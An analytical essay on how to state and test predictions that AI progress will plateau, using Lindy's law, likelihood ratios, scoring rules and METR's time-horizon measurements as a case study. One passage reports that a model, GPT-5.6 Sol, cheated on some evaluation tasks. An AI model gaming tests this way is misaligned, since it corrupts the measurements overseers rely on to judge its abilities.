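Alexander's fallback is often called Lindy's law. It gives a trend that is *a* years old an a/(a + x) chance of lasting at least another *x* years. The trend lasts that long if no more than a/(a + x) of its life is over, and if we observe it at a random moment in its life, the probability of that is also a/(a + x). The chance that it ends sooner is x/(a + x). Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the trend was seven years old in 2026, and his 22% chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2). The chance that it lasts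 at least another seven years is 50%.

The 22% depends heavily on the start date. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative, which gives 18%. A start date of September 2024, when reasoning models appeared and the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster, gives about 55% as of May 2026. The rule also counts any change of shape as an end, including a speed-up, so the chance of a plateau must be lower than the rule's figure.

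The claim that a trend lasts as long again "on average" is also ambiguous. In the rule above, the *median* remaining life equals the present age, and the mean is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signs of alien technology might last, uses a version in which the *mean* remaining life is proportional to age. If the mean remaining life equals the age, a seven-year-old trend has a 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, chance of ending within two years.

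The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised the median version in 1993. He had used it in 1969 to give the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Caves (2000) replied with cases where the rule is absurd. It would give a woman on her 50th birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. It would also give a 30-minute timer that has run for 20 minutes a two-in-three chance of running for at least 10 more, although exactly 10 remain.

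In a follow-up with the same main title, Caves (2008) located the error in the derivation of Gott's rule. A randomly chosen moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in a trend's life, but once we know the trend's age, we should take our prior beliefs about how long such trends last, discard the durations that are now too short, and rescale the rest. The result matches Gott's rule only for one special prior, which contains no typical time scale, so Caves concludes that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scales.

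This objection seems right. It limits the 22% to roughly the use Alexander made of it, as a default for people who claim to know nothing about the process. Forecasters who know how fast companies can build data centres, or how long similar trends have lasted, should use that knowledge instead.

The maximum of a bounded index creates a time scale, much as the timer's setting does. The linear trend in the invented readings had lasted five years at the start of 2025 and would reach 100 about 4.2 years later. The duration rule gives a 55% chance that the trend continues past that point, which is impossible because the index cannot exceed 100.

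A forecaster can avoid the contradiction by applying the rule to the trend in logits, which never reaches the maximum. With a ceiling of 100, that trend takes the index to 90 in about 4.2 years, and the rule gives the trend a 55% chance of lasting that long. The probability of reaching 90 by then is a different quantity, because the trend could also break upwards and get there sooner. An effective ceiling below 90 would keep the index from reaching 90 however long the trend had lasted, and the trend's age doesn't indicate whether such a ceiling exists.

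## Stating a plateau prediction that later data can refute

"Growth will level off eventually" is true of every rising bounded index, so no reading can refute it. If the index is still rising in 2030, the plateau may come in 2031. The claim also can't be used to predict whether the index will cross a threshold, because the index could pass 90 before levelling off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that AI progress could end as the rise in the airspeed record did, and asks whether that means the graph will never reach the line marked "high". The graph will stay below that line only if it levels off before reaching it.

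A refutable prediction has to rule out some readings that could really occur. Suppose that in January 2025 a forecaster expects the invented index, then at 64, to stop near 80. She would need to publish:

1. The level, with a margin on both sides, such as 80 plus or minus 4. Without an upper margin, one lucky reading of 80.5 would refute her. Without a lower one, a stall at 65 would count as a success.
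2. The dates between which the prediction holds, such as January 2029 to January 2031.
3. The exact version of the index, including its questions and marking rules.
4. The rule for which readings count, such as the publisher's own January figure, with a repeat test of any record.
5. A rival forecast, such as the logistic with a ceiling of 100.
6. The result that would make her give the prediction up, such as a confirmed reading above 84 at any time before February 2031.

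The rule for readings matters most when the index tracks the best of many systems. If forty AI systems all have a true score of 80, measured with a standard error of 2 points, there is a 60% chance that at least one will score above 84 by luck. Retesting the record-holder largely solves this, because a system with a true score of 80 would exceed 84 again only about 2% of the time.

A forecaster who leaves out the rival forecast can lose money. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered an even-odds bet that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Their estimated chance of winning fell as low as 8% on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question on the prediction-market site Manifold. One of the bettors later saw that the existing trend had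 already implied a loss, which he could have found before betting by extending the trend to the deadline.

### When the forecasts separate

The right deadline depends on when the rival forecasts move apart. The three curves fitted to the six invented readings give these forecasts for 1 January of each year:

| Year | Line | Logistic, L = 100 | Logistic, L = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 71.9 | 72.3 | 68.4 |
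| 2027 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 72.5 |
| 2028 | 89.7 | 85.1 | 75.2 |
| 2029 | 98.6 | 89.4 | 77.0 |

Suppose each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. When two forecasts are 4 points apart, a reading will land closer to the wrong one about 16% of the time, so a smaller gap makes a weak test. The logistics with ceilings of 80 and 100 are 3.9 points apart in 2026 and 7.0 in 2027. The line and the logistic with a ceiling of 80 are 3.6 points apart in 2026 and 8.4 in 2027, so a plateau at 80 can be tested from 2027. The line and the logistic with a ceiling of 100 are only 1.4 points apart in 2027 and don't differ by 4 points until 2028.

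If the total uncertainty is 4 points instead of 2, the gap has to be 8 points. The line then separates from the lower logistic in 2027, the two logistics separate in 2028, and the line separates from the higher logistic in 2029. (That last comparison hardly needs a reading, because the line passes 100 two months later.)

A plateau prediction is hard to refute if its deadline comes too early. If a forecaster predicts only that the index will not pass 84 by January 2027, the prediction will almost certainly hold even if the index exactly follows a logistic with a ceiling of 100. With an error of 2 points, the January 2027 reading would have only a 1% chance of exceeding 84. That chance would rise to about 70% in January 2028 and over 99% in January 2029.

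If she publishes the whole path of her forecast as well as the upper limit, she can learn something from the 2027 reading instead of waiting until 2029.

### How much one reading tells us

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reading favours one forecast over another. It is the probability of the reading under the first forecast divided by its probability under the second. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, a reading y favours forecast f₁ over forecast f₂ by

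exp(((y − f₂)² − (y − f₁)²) / (2s²))

Suppose the 2027 reading is 79. The logistic with a ceiling of 100 misses it by 0.4 points, and the logistic with a ceiling of 80 misses it by 6.5. The reading favours the higher ceiling by about 200 to 1 if the standard deviation s is 2, but by slightly less than 4 to 1 if s is 4. Doubling s divides the exponent by four, so the new ratio is the fourth root of the old one.

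The choice of s therefore matters most in the calculation, and 2 points is almost certainly too small because it covers only the error in the new reading. The six past readings also have errors, which make the fitted parameters uncertain. If those errors also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation of the 2027 forecast error is about 2.6 for the logistic with a ceiling of 100 and about 3 for the line.

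The shape of the curve adds more uncertainty. With the ceiling still at 100, a Gompertz curve fitted to the same readings forecasts 75.5 for 2027, and a Richards curve with ν = 2 forecasts 83.1. An uncertainty of about 4 points is more realistic, so a reading of 79 is only mild evidence against a plateau at 80.

A reading of 75 would slightly favour the logistic curve with a ceiling of 80 over the one with a ceiling of 100. But the Gompertz forecast is almost exactly 75, and that curve has a ceiling of 100. The reading would therefore be evidence of a slower approach to the ceiling, which is easy to mistake for evidence of a lower ceiling.

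### High readings and flat stretches

The forecaster predicted a plateau at 80 and ruled out any reading above 84. A confirmed reading of 88 therefore refutes the prediction, even if the index falls back to 80 the following year.

A flat stretch is much weaker evidence for a plateau, because a rising curve can also produce one. Its strength depends on how large a rise the rival forecast predicted. Suppose the index is at 80 and the rival is a logistic with a ceiling of 100 and the fitted rate of 0.39 a year. The rival predicts a rise of 5.5 points in the next year, so an unchanged reading favours a plateau by about 7 to 1, assuming errors of 2 points in each reading. If the index is at 97 instead, the same rival predicts a rise of less than one point, and an unchanged reading favours a plateau by only 1.06 to 1.

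Ten years of vaccination coverage near 85% are strong evidence of a plateau below 100%, because a logistic curve approaching 100% would have risen well above 85% in that time. A single year without growth at 97 is almost no evidence of such a plateau.

The index must also be able to register a further rise. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system is estimated to succeed half the time. METR (2026) reported in February that even its expanded task set was nearly saturated and that it needed longer tasks. If the measured horizon had then stopped rising, the cause could have been a shortage of long tasks rather than a plateau in ability. Anyone predicting a plateau in such an index should say in advance how to distinguish these two causes, for instance by requiring that the best system still fail a certain share of the longest tasks.

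### Updating as readings arrive

A forecaster who starts with probabilities for several curves can multiply each by the likelihood of the new reading and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Starting from equal weights on the three curves, a 2027 reading of 79 gives:

| Standard deviation | Line | Logistic, L = 100 | Logistic, L = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 40% | 60% | 0.3% |
| 4 points | 42% | 46% | 12% |

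The reading hardly helps distinguish the line from the higher logistic, whichever standard deviation is right. It lowers the probability of the plateau, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the standard deviation. A forecaster who had used a standard deviation of 2 points would now think the question settled.

If the forecasts are off because the fitted parameters are off, they will tend to be off in the same direction every year, so the likelihood ratios from each January's reading can't simply be multiplied together as if the readings were independent evidence. Suppose the readings for 2027 and 2028 fall exactly on the logistic with a ceiling of 100. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4 points, the readings favour that logistic over the lower one by about 96 to 1. If each error instead combines a separate measurement error with a standard deviation of 2 points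 and a shared error with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, the total standard deviation is still 4, but the ratio falls to about 21 to 1.

That is still good evidence, but much weaker than 96 to 1. We can avoid double counting by asking how probable the second reading was given the first. In practice, this usually means refitting each curve after every reading and scoring its forecast of the next one.

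### Scoring probability forecasts

Many forecasters would rather give a probability, such as a 10% chance that the index will exceed 84 by January 2029, than a flat prediction. A single result can't prove such a forecast wrong, but the forecast can be given a Brier score or a log score, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened.

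| Probability of exceeding 84 | Brier score if it does | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it does | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |

Under both scores, a forecaster does best in expectation by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is q but reports p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. The scores differ mainly in how they penalize near-certain forecasts that fail. The Brier score penalizes a failed forecast of 1% almost as much as a failed forecast of 0%, whereas the log score gives the second an infinite penalty. The log score seems better for plateau predictions, because people who make them often say that something will "never" happen.

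The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them, so scoring them and updating how much to trust each one are the same calculation. For example, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky 16%, to an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano at first suggested that anyone who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if it happened, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if it didn't. These are the likelihood ratios, 16/8 and 92/84. He later added that it would also be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

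AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which doubles Yudkowsky's weight under the original rule. If they had not, it would have taken about eight such questions, all with the same result, to move the weights equally far the other way. People who disagree only about whether an event is unlikely or very unlikely can learn much more if it happens than if it doesn't.

A forecast of the reading itself can also be scored by the probability density it assigned to the result, which penalizes false precision. Suppose two forecasters both expect 72.5 in 2027, one with a standard deviation of 2 and the other with 4. The first assigned twice as much density as the second to a reading of 72.5, but the second assigned about 26 times as much as the first to a reading of 79.

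Good scores on past readings don't help much in choosing between models that gave similar values for those readings. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models to METR's time-horizon data. The models fit about equally well and were almost equally well calibrated, but their forecasts differed greatly. To separate such models by score, a forecaster has to use readings from after the forecasts diverge.

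### Looking until something is flat

Someone who checks often enough will eventually find an apparent plateau. Between January 2029 and January 2030, the logistic with a ceiling of 100 rises by 3.2 points. If both readings have errors of 2 points, there is a 13% chance that the second will be no higher than the first. A person who follows ten such indexes has a 75% chance of seeing at least one that appears to have stopped rising. If she then writes an article about that one, readers can't know about the other nine.

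The same thing happens when a forecaster runs many tests on one index. The forecaster can compare the last two readings, then the last three, then try the logit scale, then drop an outlier. Each choice may be defensible, but together they make it more likely that noise will be mistaken for a plateau.

The simplest remedy is to name one test and one date beforehand. A forecaster who wants to check after every reading can instead fix both the plateau forecast and the rival forecast in advance, including their error distributions, and update the likelihood ratio each time. If the rival is right, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 to 1 in favour of the plateau is at most 1 in 20, however many readings arrive. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds because the ratio starts at 1 and, if the rival is right, its average stays at 1. If the ratio reached 20 more than one time in 20,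 the average ratio for a forecaster who stopped at 20 would be above 1.

The guarantee fails if the rival's errors are larger than she assumed, or if she chooses the plateau's level after seeing the readings. For example, it covers a level of 80 chosen in 2025, but not a level of 83 chosen in 2030 to fit the last three readings.

### Ways to escape refutation

Publishers sometimes revise an index while a prediction about it is still open. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its time horizons, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, as *METR Time Horizons* describes. Its estimates of AI progress became much faster than the previous estimate of a doubling every seven months. A commenter on Manifold noticed that the new version had also raised the values for late 2025, which would make growth during 2026 look slower because it started from a higher base. A prediction about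 a level avoids this dependence on the starting value, although revisions to the final value can still affect it.

A forecaster can fairly declare beforehand that a large revision to the index will void the prediction, but she can't fairly decide that the new version is incomparable only after it has gone against her. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* had a clause under which it might resolve as not applicable if METR stopped publishing a headline result and its later tests were too different to compare. Another question on the site accepted a successor index of comparable difficulty. If the publisher has tested the same systems on both versions, it is better to convert the threshold from the old version to the new one, because the prediction then still stands and there is less room for argument.

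Moving the ceiling is harder to excuse. If the index reaches 86 and a new fit puts the plateau at 92, the original prediction has failed and 92 is a new one, though the forecaster may say that she was right about the plateau and slightly wrong about its height. Curves with a free ceiling make it very easy to move the plateau, because the fitted ceiling tends to rise with the data, as Van den Bulte and Lilien found. She can legitimately announce that she will refit every January, as long as each refit's forecast for the following year counts in her score. She can also make the predicted level depend on an audit of faulty questions, if the auditors don't know which result would help her.

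Many plateau predictions make an exception for breakthroughs. A reader of Redwood Research's blog predicted that AI progress would level off before 2026 "unless another architectural breakthrough achieves scale". In the same comment, the reader credited reasoning, agents and larger-scale reinforcement learning with keeping progress going after earlier methods ran out. If such breakthroughs usually drive the trend, the exception leaves little for later data to refute. Wharton researchers' prediction of a plateau in AI time horizons has a similar exception.

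An exemption is acceptable if the forecaster states what would count as a breakthrough and who will decide, but she should also say how likely she thinks one is. Suppose she gives a 30% chance to a breakthrough by 2029, and gives the index an 80% chance of passing 84 if one happens and a 5% chance otherwise. Her overall probability of passing 84 is 27.5%, and that is the number to score. Saying only that the index "will level off near 80 unless there's a breakthrough" would make her sound much more confident than that.

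Finally, a forecaster can place the plateau where nobody can check it, such as in 2060, or at 99 on an index with an error of 2 points. Declaring such a prediction early doesn't make it testable, even if the forecaster sincerely believes it. The remedy is to add predictions that can be checked sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's forecast. It praises Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better with more precision and intermediate steps. It then restates the forecast in a form that can be "falsified or proven true", and gives it a probability of about 6%.

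Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that very fast progress in 2025 might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by the time GPT-5 came out in August. The horizon was then only a little over 2 hours. It had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but not nearly enough for the most aggressive forecasts. This intermediate result was a reason to think very fast progress less likely, without waiting for the final date.

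### The eight-hour bet

In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who studies theoretical models of intelligent agents, made a plateau prediction on the forum LessWrong that could clearly fail. He bet Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, that METR's time horizons would plateau before 8 hours. Another user offered to take Kokotajlo's side and bet that time horizons would reach at least 8 hours by 2027. The measure has no built-in maximum, so Wyeth couldn't rely on one to produce the plateau.

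He had set out his doubts in *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. The trend line had few points, he argued, and it combined ordinary language models with reasoning models, which reach longer horizons by a different method. He saw no principled reason to expect the line to continue. He also thought that tasks lasting between about 4 and 16 hours would require an AI system to build a sophisticated model of the problem, which he didn't expect current systems to do.

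Both men said what would change their minds, which most predictions leave out, and this made the bet useful beyond the money at stake. Kokotajlo agreed that if the horizons faltered, he would expect powerful AI significantly later. Wyeth said that if the trend continued, he would become very worried that artificial general intelligence was near.

The rival forecast was that the trend would continue. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2.28 hours in August 2025. According to Manifold, reaching 8 hours by August 2026 would require a doubling time of 7 months, which was METR's own estimate of the long-run trend. At that rate, the horizon would pass Wyeth's limit several months before 2027.

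Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an early false sign of a plateau. The LessWrong user tdko, who posted METR's results as they came out, reported that its horizon was 1 hour 53 minutes, slightly below GPT-5's. One commenter replied that he had predicted this and had expected the exponential to become a sigmoid, though he added that it was only one data point. It was weaker evidence than even that caveat suggests, because continued exponential growth would have produced a rise too small to detect. Sonnet 4.5 came out less than two months after GPT-5, and in that time a doubling time of 4 to 7 months would have raised the horizon only to about 2.7 to 3.1 hours, which is within GPT-5's own 95% interval of 1 to 4.5 hours.

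The intervals are this wide because a time horizon is itself the result of a curve fit. METR (2026) usually has each system attempt each task eight times, marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and fits

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the logistic function, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When a system passes most of the available tasks, only a few long ones determine h. One of the main authors of METR's original study warned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

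Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This was well above GPT-5, but the interval extended far to either side of 8 hours, so the result couldn't settle the bet. Wyeth wrote that he would probably lose. (The success rate had to be part of the terms. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes.)

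In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Wyeth conceded, saying he was still surprised by the score, and Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly. METR then found an error in its modelling and corrected the estimate to 12 hours, which tdko also recorded. The correction didn't change the outcome, but one of that size could have reversed it if the first estimate had been 9 hours, which is a good reason to require a margin.

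Wyeth added a note to his original post saying he had been wrong, and wrote that he now considered very short timelines more likely than not, though not only because of this measure. METR had introduced version 1.1 while the bet was open, but Wyeth didn't argue that it was a different index, or that Opus 4.6 was the kind of breakthrough he had meant to exclude.

The bet refuted a plateau below 8 hours but is no evidence against one at 30 hours, and a new bet at that level would be harder to settle. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster describes giving a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, somewhat above the long-run trend, and deciding within weeks that this was too low. The essay also warns that new tasks may not keep up with the models, so anyone betting on a plateau at 30 hours would first have to make sure that someone was going to build enough tasks longer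 than that.

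## A test case: the predicted plateau in AI time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed METR's time horizon as a way to express AI capabilities in terms of human ones. The time horizon has no maximum, because a task can always be longer. An accuracy score, however, must flatten as it nears 100%, regardless of how the underlying ability changes, so it can't show whether that ability is growing exponentially.

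Time horizons have no maximum by definition, but a dispute about whether they will plateau is still a good test of the methods for bounded indexes. A forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from the data or from a mechanism, as does anyone who predicts that a test score will stop at 80, below its maximum. Time horizons also have a practical ceiling, because METR calculates them from pass rates on a fixed set of tasks and cannot use those tasks to measure the horizon of a model that passes them all.

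### METR's exponential

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the record-setting horizons:

ln h = β₀ + β₁d

Here h is the horizon and d is the model's release date. Because log h is linear in d, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every ln 2 / β₁. For models released from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, and the line accounted for 98% of the variation in log h.

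The doubling time depends on the date from which the line is fitted. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the enlarged version from January 2026, puts it at 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of this speed-up comes from the new tasks, which lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. But the doubling time also shortened on the old tasks, to 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024, so the readings were bending upwards on a logarithmic scale.

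METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve instead. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, and small differences in the data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of the curve is fitted. The second is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

### The Wharton sigmoid

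In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid to METR's data on 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper. That is suspicious, because poorly determined fits often put the inflection point near the present. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

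Two of the data points give a rough estimate of the curve's ceiling, which the paper doesn't state. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in June. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the fit implied that horizons would level off at around 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

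Ge, Bastani and Bastani concede that the comparison between the errors of 27 and 340 isn't fair. METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. They fitted their sigmoid by minimising errors in minutes, and then scored both curves in minutes. In logarithms, a 20% error counts the same for every model. In squared minutes, it counts about a thousand times as much for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, as for GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes. The sigmoid also has three parameters to the exponential's two, and both errors were calculated on the data used for fitting.

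Scoring in logarithms would probably reverse the ranking. A logistic curve with the same inflection point and a ceiling of 200 minutes, drawn through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, puts GPT-4 at about 6 seconds in March 2023, roughly a fiftieth of the measured value. That error is just over 5 minutes, which hardly affects a total scored in minutes but is very large in logarithms.

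A forecaster who cares only about the next year might accept a curve that fits 2025 and fails on 2023, but the evidence for a plateau would then come almost entirely from the five record-setting models of 2025, which is very little data for estimating a ceiling. METR had also published a sixth result in December, seven weeks before the date on the paper, giving Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, well above 200 minutes. The 95% interval began at 110 minutes, so this result alone couldn't refute the curve, but including it would almost certainly have raised the fitted ceiling.

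### How staggered sigmoids imitate an exponential

The paper's second model is more interesting because it offers a reason for a plateau. It treats the horizon as a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Base ability, b, comes from training larger models on more data. Reasoning ability, r, counts only for models trained to reason, the first of which was OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their scale. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability.

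A product like this can look just like exponential growth. Suppose a horizon starts at 1 minute and three technologies each eventually multiply it by ten. Each factor is 1 + 9σ(2(t − m)), where σ is the logistic function, t is the time in years and the midpoints m are years 2, 4 and 6. From year 1 to year 6, the horizon is 2.1, 6.4, 19, 63, 185 and 541 minutes. It roughly triples every year, and a straight line fits its logarithm almost perfectly. These six readings are practically the same whether or not a fourth technology follows. If none does, the next three readings are 891, 984 and 998 minutes, but if one arrives on schedule, the tripling continues.

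Ge, Bastani and Bastani prove a theorem about a simpler product, of k identical logistic curves with inflection points a distance α ≥ 2 apart. Before the first inflection point, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Between the first and the last, it is roughly

exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

The growth rate, k − x/α, therefore falls steadily as the technologies saturate one after another, and the product levels off after the last inflection point.

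The logarithm of a logistic curve always bends downwards, so the growth rate of a product of such curves always falls. Such a product is a poor match for METR's readings, whose growth rate had been rising. The fitted model avoids this problem through the 1 in its reasoning term, which lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and a great deal later. The theorem omits that 1, so it supports an eventual plateau better than it supports the fitted curve.

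The researchers say that the multiplicative assumption still needs validation. They also say that, under their model, the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives, and that we can judge this only from knowledge of the field. This seems right, and it means the fit itself provides little evidence about when progress will stop.

### The next two models

Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that settled the eight-hour bet. The table gives the corrected figure. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. The forecasts are approximate reconstructions from the 15 horizons in the paper's data.

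| Model | Simple sigmoid | METR's seven-month line | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours | 12 hours (5.3–66) |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | at least 16 hours (8.5–55) |

The simple sigmoid clearly failed. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were tested on the enlarged set of tasks, which gave some models longer horizons, so a fair comparison needs a higher ceiling. But even raising the ceiling by 55%, as much as GPT-5's horizon rose, puts it at only about 5 hours 10 minutes, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval and far below the bottom of Mythos Preview's. The raw results are also evidence against the sigmoid. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time.

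METR's trend line, with a doubling time of seven months, did almost as badly. It had no ceiling, but in early 2026 it was barely distinguishable from a curve with one, and both forecasts for Opus 4.6 were about a quarter of the measured 12 hours. The faster trends were much more accurate. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the enlarged set in August 2025, a doubling time of 131 days gives 9.3 hours by early February and one of 89 days gives 14.7 hours, so the measured value lies between them.

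In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander ranks the Wharton fit first in a mock hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids, and he was right about this curve. He is less fair in saying that the team predicted a plateau as the likely future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani wrote that their goal was to highlight the fragility of exponential forecasts, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They had a point about fragility, since the seven-month extrapolation failed within two weeks, but it failed because growth was faster than it predicted, while they had a slowdown in mind.

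The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is harder to defend. *Position* is subtitled "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", whereas the February title was a question. Its abstract otherwise makes the same argument and adds a sensible call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. But the February paper said that data alone could not rule out either exponential growth or a plateau, and if so, the data can't support the new title.

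*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* presents four curves that fit the data equally well but give different forecasts. The curve with steady exponential growth reaches a horizon of one month of human work in September 2028, and one of those with accelerating growth reaches it in November 2027. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches it.

### A ruler with few marks at the top

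Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take humans 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest are estimates. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and none takes more than 30. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The shortage of long tasks could easily hide a plateau lasting months. Mythos Preview's interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR points out that comparisons between models are a bit more precise than this suggests, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

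It could also produce a false plateau. If models kept improving but a few faulty long tasks stayed unsolved, the estimates could stall near the top of the range. The way METR scores cheating can have a similar effect. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust. The first is below Mythos Preview's and could be mistaken for a plateau, while the last would be a sharp acceleration.

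The curve fitted to each model's results adds further uncertainty. In March 2026, METR examined how much its modelling assumptions mattered, after finding that a penalty term had made every success curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this had raised the horizon by up to 20%. Other reasonable choices changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 even more:

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
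| First published estimate | about 14.5 hours |
| Penalty removed | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in human task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise and rare slips | 5 hours 9 minutes |

The 9-hour estimate looks paradoxical because giving the model extra passes shortened its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve shallow. With no tasks beyond 30 hours to constrain its far end, a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter one.

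Noise in the human times has a similar effect. The longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, which lengthens the horizons of models that pass those tasks. METR's rough correction cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, with great uncertainty. The private-task estimate is lower mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

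Most of these adjustments shorten recent horizons more than old ones, so they would make the trend somewhat less steep. None brings horizons down to the 200-minute ceiling. Only the last row, which combines three adjustments in the plateau's favour, comes down to the ceiling once the ceiling is raised by 55%. METR still considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of curve.

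The growth rate is easier to measure than the level, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong too.

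The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated this difficulty and compared it with human time. Difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability improved steadily, the time horizon would grow quickly up to about 30 minutes and then more slowly, and someone fitting a sigmoid at that point could mistake the slowdown for an approaching ceiling. Record horizons passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, so this unevenness can't explain the rapid growth since then.

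### After July 2026

The Wharton product model follows almost the same path as METR's seven-month line until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. Earlier readings therefore can't show which of the two is better, though they can show that both were too low. The line stood at just under 5 hours at the start of July. In the product model, reasoning was then at about half its eventual strength and could add less than one more doubling, while base ability, 19 months past its inflection point, probably had little left to add. This suggests a plateau of roughly 10 hours, which Mythos Preview had probably passed by April.

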